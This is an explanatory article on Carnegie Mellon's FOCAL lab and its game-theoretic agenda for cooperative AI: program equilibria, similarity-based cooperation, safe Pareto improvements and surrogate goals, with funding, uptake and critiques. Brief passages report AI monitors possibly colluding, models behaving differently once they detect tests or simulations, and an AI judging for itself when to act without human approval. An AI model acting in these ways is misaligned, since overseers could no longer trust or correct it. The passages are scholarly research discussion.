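# Influence and criticism of FOCAL's game-theoretic approach to AI safety

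## The lab, its agenda and its backers

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) is a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that develops game theory and decision theory for advanced AI agents. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and decision theory is the study of what makes a single choice rational. The university announced in February 2022 that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer would lead the lab. FOCAL is part of cooperative AI, a young field whose researchers want AI systems to reach outcomes that serve all parties and to avoid harmful conflict. The lab's researchers have proposed that agents could cooperate because they can read each other's code, or because they are alike. They have also proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents play a game that leave every player at least as well off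 as they would have been without the change, however they would have played. Much of the praise and much of the published criticism of these ideas comes from people who have worked with the lab or shared its funders.

### Some game theory

Many of the lab's examples start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

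| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bob defects, Alice gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Alice does better by defecting either way, and so does Bob, so both defect and get 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Yet both would be better off if they both cooperated and got 3 each. Going from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. Going from 1, 1 to 5, 0 would not, because Bob would get less.

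The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, one in which the players' interests partly align and partly diverge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines "conflict" as any outcome of such a game that allows a Pareto improvement. Mutual defection fits this definition, as do wars, lawsuits and overfishing.

Talk alone does not help Alice and Bob, because either one still gains 2 points by breaking a promise to cooperate. A credible commitment would help. This is a binding promise about future behaviour that others have good reason to believe. Suppose Alice can bind herself to do whatever Bob does, and Bob can check this. Bob then gets 3 points if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he cooperates. People usually need courts, contracts or reputations to make such promises believable. Much of the lab's work is about what could do the same for promises between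 machines.

### The argument of the 2023 agenda

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), published at AAAI, a large AI conference, sets out the programme. Caspar Oesterheld was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Conitzer and Oesterheld begin by predicting that as AI systems control more of the world, the systems will encounter each other more often and with more at stake. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time and automated high-frequency traders played a major role. They expect similar trouble from vehicles, power grids and weapons.

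One market crash is weak evidence for a trend, but powerful organisations now share the forecast. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) starts from the expectation that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* states the same expectation, but adds that most present cases are still teams of agents controlled by a single actor.

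Conitzer and Oesterheld use a version of the Traveler's Dilemma to answer the objection that well-aligned agents, whose goals match those of the people they serve, would never get into such trouble. Two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service. Humanity cares only about the quality of the whole service, which equals that of the worse half. Each agent's score is that same number plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if the two tied. If both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10, the other then does best by dropping to 5, and the undercutting ends only at 0, where each scores 2. This is the only equilibrium, and ordinary learning algorithms that track only the learner's own payoff would end up there. Adding more quality levels brings the agents' goals as close to humanity's as one likes without changing the result. So aligning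 each agent separately is not enough in principle, though the example does not show how many real services work this way.

The claim that game theory is the right tool, and will become more so as AI advances, has less argument behind it. Conitzer and Oesterheld grant that researchers can also study cooperation through experiments or by observing people, but they think game theory is the most natural foundation because it already describes agents that each pursue their own objectives. That is plausible for an ideal agent, but whether it holds for trained neural networks depends on how those networks behave. Even sympathetic authors hedge here. Hammond and colleagues, who include Conitzer and Oesterheld, concede in a footnote that it is contentious to picture agents as "selecting" among equilibria.

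The most distinctive part of the agenda concerns how software differs from people. Different users may run copies of the same agent, so an agent can encounter a near-copy of itself and reason that the copy will choose as it does. Agents may also be able to read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each prefer cleaning up their own town to fighting global warming, though both would be better off if both funded climate work instead. If AI systems with public code manage the funds, each could make its donation depend on what it reads in the other's code.

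Simulation is the strangest case. In the "trust game", player 1 may give 10 dollars to player 2. The money triples on the way, and player 2 may then send some back. If player 2 returned 15 dollars, for example, player 1 would gain 5 and player 2 would gain 15. But on the usual analysis player 2 would keep all 30 dollars, so player 1 gives nothing and both miss out. If player 1 can simulate player 2 before deciding, a player 2 that receives 30 dollars cannot tell whether it is in the real game or the simulation. If it is in the simulation, returning money leads player 1 to give in the real game. How much it should return depends on how likely it is to be a simulation, and philosophers have not settled how to calculate such probabilities.

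Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude from these differences that the field needs new theory, which may open ways to cooperate that people do not have. The older ways have known limits. The standard one is to repeat the game, with both players cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. With the payoffs in the table above, a player who defects first gets 5 once and 1 per round afterwards, instead of 3 every round, so cooperation holds as long as each player values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation in repeated games can also be fragile. In a 2015 model by Catherine Moon and Conitzer, in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, a small change in conditions could turn full cooperation into none. Another way is stepwise disarmament, where players take turns giving up options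 and each checks the other's last step. This is not always possible, and working out whether it is possible is computationally intractable in general.

Most of the new routes to cooperation allow many equilibria, good and bad, and if each player aims for the one that favours it, they may not reach any equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld also report that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs that read each other. A cooperative equilibrium can exist without any learning algorithm finding it, which is a serious gap in an agenda meant for machines that learn.

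In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer lists five research directions for the lab:

- Designing preferences, beliefs and identities for AI means choosing what an agent wants, what it believes and where one agent ends and another begins, with cooperation in mind.
- Open-source game theory and multilateral commitments covers games between agents that can read each other's code, and promises that bind several parties at once.
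- The foundations of multi-agent learning concern what agents end up doing when they learn in each other's company.
- Work on decision-theoretic foundations for game theory asks how an agent should choose when its choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do.
- Research on self-locating beliefs asks what an agent should think when it may be one of several copies, or a simulation.

### Money and people

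The lab's first funding came from two sources. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, gave $500,000 as its first major grant, according to its *Announcements*. The Center on Emerging Risk Research gave $3 million. The agenda paper acknowledges both funders, listing the Center under its later name, Polaris Ventures. CAIF says it is itself funded by a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures.

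The lab's current finances are less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants dates the FOCAL grant from 2021 to 2025 and shows no renewal, but the list was last updated in December 2024.

Conitzer directs the lab and, according to Carnegie Mellon University, is also a professor at Oxford. Oesterheld, who co-wrote the agenda, has left the lab and now works mainly on something else. The page *Caspar Oesterheld* from MATS, a research training programme where Oesterheld has been a mentor, lists a completed doctorate, a past post as FOCAL's assistant director and a current job at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. At Redwood, Oesterheld studies how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

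### Uptake in cooperative AI

The survey by Hammond and colleagues, which CAIF published in February 2025 as its first technical report, makes the fullest use of the lab's ideas. It has 44 authors and sorts the dangers of interacting AI agents into three kinds of failure and seven risk factors. It lists six directions for research on conflict and cites work by Conitzer or Oesterheld under four of them. One of them is building trust through mutual transparency. Another takes up the finding behind safe Pareto improvements, that telling agents to pursue something other than their true objectives can sometimes guarantee a gain for everyone. The survey also devotes a whole paragraph to the reasoning by which an agent might cooperate with its near-copy.

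Hammond and colleagues give this work a prominent place but endorse it cautiously. They write that many results on commitment and transparency are "still very much theoretical in nature" and call practical mechanisms an open problem. They also deliberately go beyond game theory, drawing on security and the study of complex systems.

The lab has a smaller part in the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching. The foundation's eight-week online course, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, has game theory and mixed-motive settings as its second topic. *Foundations of Cooperative AI Through an LLM Lens*, by course participant josephhewson1, mentions the agenda paper as first-week reading. A later unit, *4 Cooperative Agents*, stresses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and opponent shaping, which means influencing how another agent learns. Opponent shaping comes from machine learning research outside FOCAL.

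In January 2022, Conitzer gave a talk titled "AI Agents May Cooperate Better if They Don't Resemble Us" in the seminar series of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Of the 15 talks CAIF lists from June 2025 to November 2026, one is plainly about an idea from the lab, safe Pareto improvements. The speaker is Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas at Austin, who holds a CAIF fellowship. Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student of Conitzer's at FOCAL, also holds one, according to CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

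The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) spending may be a better guide to its priorities than its reading list. Of the 12 grants it lists, only FOCAL's has the stated aim of developing new decision theory and game theory for machines. Most of the others fund work on learning agents, benchmarks or language models. CAIF had less reason to fund a second, similar project while FOCAL's grant was still running, but the list still clearly leans toward other kinds of work.

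### The 2026 funding call

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, CAIF and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind set an August deadline and expected to name the winners in autumn. This is far more than CAIF ever gave FOCAL, so it matters whether the funders want FOCAL's kind of theory.

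Schmidt Sciences cites the lab's agenda paper only twice, once in a list of 13 earlier works and once for the point that agents can be copied, simulated and inspected, which complicates old solutions and enables new ones. One topic the funders want studied is very close to the lab's interests, namely how to make credible commitments without an outside enforcer, including by handing a decision to a sub-agent whose code others can check. They are especially interested in promises that depend on each other. On this topic they cite Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium, which was published long before FOCAL existed.

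The rest of the call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large populations of agents, and monitoring. The funders exclude purely conceptual or philosophical work, as well as classical game-theoretic settings unless the applicant has a credible way to apply the results to language-based agents with tools and memory. A paper in the style of the 2023 agenda would not qualify, though a project that turned one of its ideas into working infrastructure for present-day agents might.

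### Why influence is hard to measure

Almost every item above involves someone with a stake in the lab. CAIF funded FOCAL, published the 2025 survey, runs the course and the seminars, and is a partner in the 2026 call. Conitzer advised on the survey, and Oesterheld and Vojtěch Kovařík were major contributors. Kovařík did most of his work on it while at Carnegie Mellon. At least seven of the survey's authors, including Conitzer, appear on CAIF's list of grant holders. Jesse Clifton, one of the survey's organisers, gave both CAIF and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) as affiliations. CLR, which aims to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, has adopted safe Pareto improvements, but the idea partly began there. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished work that Oesterheld did as a CLR employee in 2016.

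None of this is improper. People who worry about the same unusual problem tend to find each other, and funders back researchers whose aims they share. But when a survey cites its own co-authors, or a charity assigns a paper it funded, an outsider cannot tell how much the work changed anyone's mind. FOCAL's influence is even harder to judge because the ideas predate the lab. Someone who builds agents that check each other's code, for example, may have drawn heavily on Tennenholtz's work without being influenced by FOCAL.

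People with no such tie have made little use of the lab's work in teaching, funding or research agendas, leaving aside specialists who build on a single theorem. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, which are not known to fund the lab, cite its work twice in their call and include one closely related topic, but CAIF is a partner in that call. The clearest individual case is josephhewson1, who based two blog posts on the agenda paper, one about similar agents and one about games between programs. He or she then tried to apply the paper's section on self-locating beliefs to language models, which produced few ideas that were both new and non-obvious.

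## Program equilibrium and decision theory, and whether they fit neural networks

In a program game, the two players of an ordinary game submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, so if the players submit p₁ and p₂, player 1 plays p₁(p₂) and player 2 plays p₂(p₁). Their payoffs are u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) and u₂(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ and u₂ are the payoff functions of the original game. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

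Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004, using a program that later authors call CliqueBot. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), two copies get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", which shows that every outcome the players could reach with independent strategies can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1.

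CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so even renaming a variable in one copy makes the two defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that slightly different versions of CliqueBot defect against each other.

One repair is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof. Oesterheld's 2019 repair, which predates the lab, uses simulation instead. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, one simulation can start another, but each program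 has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chain ends after 1/ε programs on average, and every program in it cooperates.

Against this program, a constant defector gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. Cooperating gets 3, so constant defection is no better than cooperating if ε is at most 1/2. Deterring occasional defection requires a smaller ε. A program that defects with a small probability x gains about 2x but loses about 3(1 − ε)x because the simulator copies its defections, so it does no better than cooperating only if ε is at most 1/3.

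FOCAL contributed research on the limits of simulation. Oesterheld's program does not extend easily to three players, because each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues designed a program that draws a random number of imaginary past rounds, then runs the other programs as if they were in earlier rounds, so the simulations must stop. If all the programs share the same random numbers, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff can be an equilibrium.

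Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without shared random numbers cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A pirate whose program defects at random with probability 3/4 can expect more than 10, because the other two cannot coordinate their punishments with its defections.

### Which equilibrium?

A folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but also that many worse outcomes can be. If Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates only 40% of the time, Alice averages 1.2 and Bob 4.2. This is also a program equilibrium, and the theory gives no reason to expect mutual cooperation instead, which would give each player 3.

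On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised with Oesterheld, then still at FOCAL, the general problem that knowing players will reach an equilibrium does little to predict their behaviour if the game has many equilibria. Oesterheld largely agreed, but replied that AI developers, unlike theorists describing human behaviour, cannot leave open which equilibrium the agents reach. Developers have to choose a training method, and that choice affects which equilibrium results. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not solve it. The lab's most developed answer is the safe Pareto improvement.

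There is some evidence that competition between programs favours cooperative equilibria. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out the outcome of every pairing of eight small programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation.

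That is encouraging, but the programs were hand-picked, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric. Oesterheld told Filan that symmetric games are easier because they have an obvious fair outcome to aim for. He was more worried about asymmetric games, in which each side prefers a different equilibrium.

### Can anyone read a neural network?

The other main objection is that advanced AI systems are not programs in the relevant sense. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, and another agent cannot read the network's strategy from them. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this a "representational bottleneck". They argue that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical and is ill-defined, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

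Cooper and colleagues accept part of this. They write that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, and they give this as a reason to prefer simulation, which only requires running the opponent. But with ε at 0.1, a single decision takes ten runs on average, and each may be a long run of a large model. With several players, Cooper and colleagues show that the expected running time is infinite when ε is small, unless the programs store and reuse earlier results. Running the opponent also requires access to its weights, which companies guard closely.

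The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, as in the trust game. A language model might be able to tell, and could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues similarly point out that testing a model from outside deters cheating only if the model cannot distinguish the tests from real use.

### Letting language models write and read the programs

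In several recent papers, researchers try to get around the problem by having language models produce or interpret readable strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But the question is easy because the opponent never changes its behaviour. It leaves out the hard part of a program game, which is predicting code that is itself predicting other code.

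Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, at the University of Washington, then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each agent saw its opponent's code from the previous round and wrote a new program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

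Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, use a language model as the learner. It reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response and improves it using the resulting scores and error reports. They report success in standard coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The main difficulty in such tasks is finding a joint plan, so they are a weak test of whether agents will keep a deal when one of them could gain by breaking it.

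*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with strategies written as short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all, and may base the decision on the other player's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each against itself. "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it, won with a score of 59.1, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other models reached the same decision as Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, so the result does not depend much on which model decides.

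But the judge also has to pick an outcome when the documents don't determine one. When Mirror meets Mirror, "share if the other would share" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Oesterheld's program breaks this kind of circle with its ε chance of cooperating. In Glass's game the language model breaks it, and it happens to choose sharing, so Glass treats this as a property of the set-up rather than the strategy.

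The results in all three papers concern the code or text of the strategies, and are little evidence of what the models would do if they played directly. An agent that submits a readable program binds itself only in the decisions that the program makes, and only if others can check that this program is the one that runs. That may be enough for a payment or a contract, but the objection still applies to any decision the network makes itself.

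### When agents can see only part of each other

Agents will often have partial information about each other, for example that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zürich, studied this case with their eight programs. One of the group, Zhijing Jin, also works with Conitzer. In their model, a program receives a signal that narrows down which opponent it faces. It cooperates if, given the signal, the probability that the opponent is one it would cooperate with is high enough. The researchers varied this threshold and how much of the uncertainty the signal removed, from none to all.

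Cooperation appeared suddenly as the signal became more informative. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, the threshold was 14% for signals about how the opponent behaves and 7% for signals about how its code is written. When they required certainty, only full transparency was enough. The single sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about how a few pairings turn out, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but less neatly.

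Duclaux and colleagues also prove that the kind of information a signal reveals matters more than the amount. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Knowing an opponent's maker or model family therefore doesn't help sustain cooperation if the opponent could defect without changing that information.

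This work does not test language models as players, although AI agents wrote most of the computer-checked proofs behind it. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their toy programs to large networks. They also treat cooperation as a danger, because AI systems meant to monitor each other might collude. On that view, a designer may want agents to know less about each other.

### Playing against a near-copy

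Program games are about which program a person should submit, whereas decision theory is about what the agent itself should choose. Suppose Alice plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against Bob, a near-copy of her, and assigns probability p to Bob making the same choice as she does.

Under causal decision theory, Alice should consider only what her choice causes. Her choice does not affect Bob's, and defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever he does, so she should defect. Under evidential decision theory, she should treat her choice as evidence about Bob's. If p is the probability that Bob makes the same choice as Alice, her expected payoff is 3p if she cooperates and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, if she defects. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Defenders of the causal view reply that this reasoning confuses evidence with influence, since Bob's choice would be the same either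 way.

The dispute affects how agents learn. On AXRP, Oesterheld described an agent that repeatedly chooses between two boxes. The environment reads the agent's program, puts $1 million in each box for every percentage point of probability the agent gives to choosing the left one, and adds $1 to the right box. An agent that always picks left gets $100 million each time, and one that always picks right gets $1. Yet minimising regret, a standard goal in learning theory, leads the agent to pick right, because the right box always holds $1 more. Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Conitzer developed an alternative theory of learning that allows an agent to cooperate with its copies.

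### Cooperation based on similarity

In 2023 Oesterheld, Conitzer and three co-authors proposed similarity-based cooperation, which requires much less information than reading each other's code. Each agent decides what to do based on a single number that measures how different its opponent is from itself. Oesterheld explained on AXRP that this can also help with the problem of too many equilibria. In symmetric games, with a natural measure of difference and some fairly strong conditions, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff. If the number can measure anything, however, the folk theorem still applies in full.

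The five researchers also tested the idea on neural networks, a more direct test than the work on written programs. They trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. Networks that started from random weights learned to defect, since rewarding similarity has no benefit until the opponent does so too. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to do well against random opponents, the networks settled on partial cooperation, though they cooperated less as training went on. A more sophisticated method, which takes into account how the opponent learns, did not work reliably.

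Filan objected that cooperating only with those who resemble you is not an attractive ideal. Oesterheld replied that only similarity in how the agents approach the game at hand matters. Hair colour is irrelevant, and even 99% identical code may not be enough, because the remaining 1% may determine whether the agent cooperates.

### What language models do with a similarity score

Some evidence suggests that as language models become more capable, the attitudes they express become more favourable to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues built a dataset of questions about "Newcomb-like" problems, in which someone else's behaviour depends on a prediction of the agent's choice or on similar reasoning. Some questions have a clear right answer, and others ask for the model's view where decision theorists disagree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) credits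 this work with first establishing the trend, and adds that Anthropic found the same in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

Kundu and colleagues, who include Conitzer, tested how models act. They had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, telling each that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, with ten trials at each level. Six models always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and cooperated fully from somewhere between 60% and 80%. The others did not fit the pattern:

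- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and not at all above that.
- GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose more or less at random, with only a slow rise in cooperation.

The models rarely mentioned the common good in their written reasoning. They cooperated mostly because they thought it would benefit them, as evidential decision theory predicts of a self-interested agent.

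Kundu and colleagues then based the score on real data, calculating it from how similarly the models answered existing tests, including moral dilemmas, science questions and personality tests. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models, including Gemini, also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde acknowledges that such cooperation can be poorly grounded, and adds that models tend to overestimate how similar they are to others.

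This is a serious problem for the mechanism because, in the theory, only similarity in how the players play the game at hand justifies cooperation. Anyone who can fake a similarity score can exploit models that accept any score they are given. The experiment shows that a similarity score can change what language models do, but it doesn't show that the models can tell when a score should change their behavior.

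### Would aligned AI solve this anyway?

Filan also questioned whether people need to do this research. If developers can build very capable AI that does what they want, they could ask it to work out how to cooperate. Oesterheld conceded the point for well-defined technical problems, such as finding better algorithms for computing equilibria. The proofs that AI agents wrote for Duclaux and colleagues suggest that AI can already do a good deal of the field's mathematics. However, Oesterheld argued that the lab's questions are more conceptual, so one cannot simply state them and expect a correct answer.

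Filan also suggested that in real life the parties can talk things over or set up a way to enforce a deal. Oesterheld mostly agreed for cases with one obviously good outcome, but replied that enforcement can make many deals possible, and the parties may still disagree about which to choose.

Oesterheld's stronger reply was that capability does not by itself produce cooperation. As in the Traveler's Dilemma, agents can respond perfectly to each other and still be stuck in a bad equilibrium. The one-shot results of Kundu and colleagues fit this. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

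## Safe Pareto improvements: adoption and objections

Program games have many possible equilibria, and the players have no agreed way to choose one. With a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the players don't have to settle that choice first. They change the game so that, however they bargain, none of them does worse than they would have in the original game.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) defines a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) as a transformation f of the players' strategies. Let p be a list of the strategies the players would originally have used, and let P be the set of all lists under consideration. Then f is an SPI if uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every p in P and every player i, where uᵢ is player i's payoff. An ordinary Pareto improvement only has to beat one known outcome, but this condition covers every p in P, so players can accept an SPI without knowing,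 or agreeing on, how they would have played.

### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two imagined countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country hands the decision to a commission because it trusts the commission's judgment more than its parliament's. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can send an army or only the country's leader.

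In an illustrative version of the game, if both countries send armies and demand the desert, they fight a war and get −5 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The payoffs are the same if both send only their leaders, except that if both demand the desert, they settle peacefully and get 1 each. If only one country sends an army, it invades and gets 5, while the other gets −6. Sending an army is therefore better whatever the other country does, so both send one and risk war.

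In the safe Pareto improvement, both countries tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue without armies | What the countries really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
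| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. If the countries would have gone to war, each now gains 6 points. Otherwise nothing changes. Neither country has to estimate how likely war was.

The argument makes two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose a strictly dominated option, meaning one that does worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and removing such options does not change how they play. This reduces the original game to its four outcomes with armies. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way.

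Oesterheld and Conitzer call both assumptions very weak. The assumption about dominated options is standard in game theory, but the one about structure is easier to doubt, because people often settle on whichever option stands out, which can depend on names and history as well as payoffs. A commission might also find it hard to fear a diplomatic quarrel as much as a war.

Each country's instruction also has to depend on the other giving the same one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such instructions can form a program equilibrium, so using the SPI requires the same ability to read the other side's commitments. Finding an SPI can also be hard. Under their two assumptions, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem can be solved quickly if the players can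 invent new options for their delegates.

### From surrogate goals to CLR's agenda

The idea began as a defence against threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed it there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017 and coined the name "surrogate goals". In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal as a "honeypot". For example, the agent might want to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. If it gives in to threats against this goal as readily as to real ones, a threatener may as well threaten to make the sphere. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, the agent's owner loses nothing of value.

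A commitment never to give in to threats would also protect the owner, but it would leave the threatener worse off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) lists avoiding this harm as one advantage of surrogate goals.

An early difficulty, raised by Baumann in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that the two sides usually do not know exactly how attractive each threat is. An owner can make the surrogate goal a more tempting target to ensure that it draws the threats, but this also makes threatening the agent more worthwhile. DiGiovanni accepts a small increase in the incentive to threaten, since a threatener needs some reason to prefer the harmless threat.

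Oesterheld and Conitzer later generalised surrogate goals into SPIs at FOCAL. Surrogate goals were CLR's own idea, so its adoption of SPIs is weak evidence that FOCAL persuaded anyone new. The idea has attracted some interest elsewhere. CLR notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed surrogate goals on a podcast and contributed to CLR's current agenda.

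DiGiovanni published that agenda in April 2026. Much of it is about keeping SPIs available to future AI systems. An obvious objection is that any AI advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would find SPIs by itself. DiGiovanni largely concedes this, writing "We agree SPIs will likely be used by default," but argues that the work is still worthwhile because this is not certain and the stakes are very high. The danger is greatest with systems capable enough to bind themselves but careless enough to do it badly.

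DiGiovanni calls the loss of the option "lock-out". For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. A developer might also cause lock-out through a rule that seems sensible, such as forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone, no one could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and expects it to add very little risk. Companies may disagree, because the AI would then judge for itself whether humans were out of reach.

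The agenda's evaluations will test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments, make mistakes about what counts as an SPI, or fail to look into SPIs before a high-stakes decision. CLR will also test whether simple help, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improves its answers. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background. CLR is therefore building a benchmark to learn which parts of the research it can hand to AI.

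CLR also plans a pitch to the technical staff who make training and deployment decisions at AI companies. CLR would ask only for precautions that take little effort, and would use examples of models' mistakes and historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

### Kovařík's caravan

Vojtěch Kovařík, who later worked at FOCAL, made the most detailed objection to SPIs in work funded by CLR. He argued that an SPI helps only if the agents bargain as they would have without it, but that once conflict is harmless, owners gain by making their agents more stubborn.

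In Kovařík's example, a merchant's caravans meet bandits. A caravan earns 3 if it gives in to armed bandits and −2 if it resists them, so it gives in. The two sides could adopt an SPI in which the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. The caravan would then earn 4 by giving in, because the ambush destroys fewer goods, but it would earn 9 by resisting.

If a fraction ε of the bandits still carry weapons, a caravan that always resists earns 9(1 − ε) − 2ε, or 9 − 11ε, on average. One that always gives in earns 4(1 − ε) + 3ε, or 4 − ε. Resisting is better when ε is below 1/2, so the merchant should order every caravan to resist once more than half the bandits are unarmed, and bandits who foresee this would rather keep their weapons.

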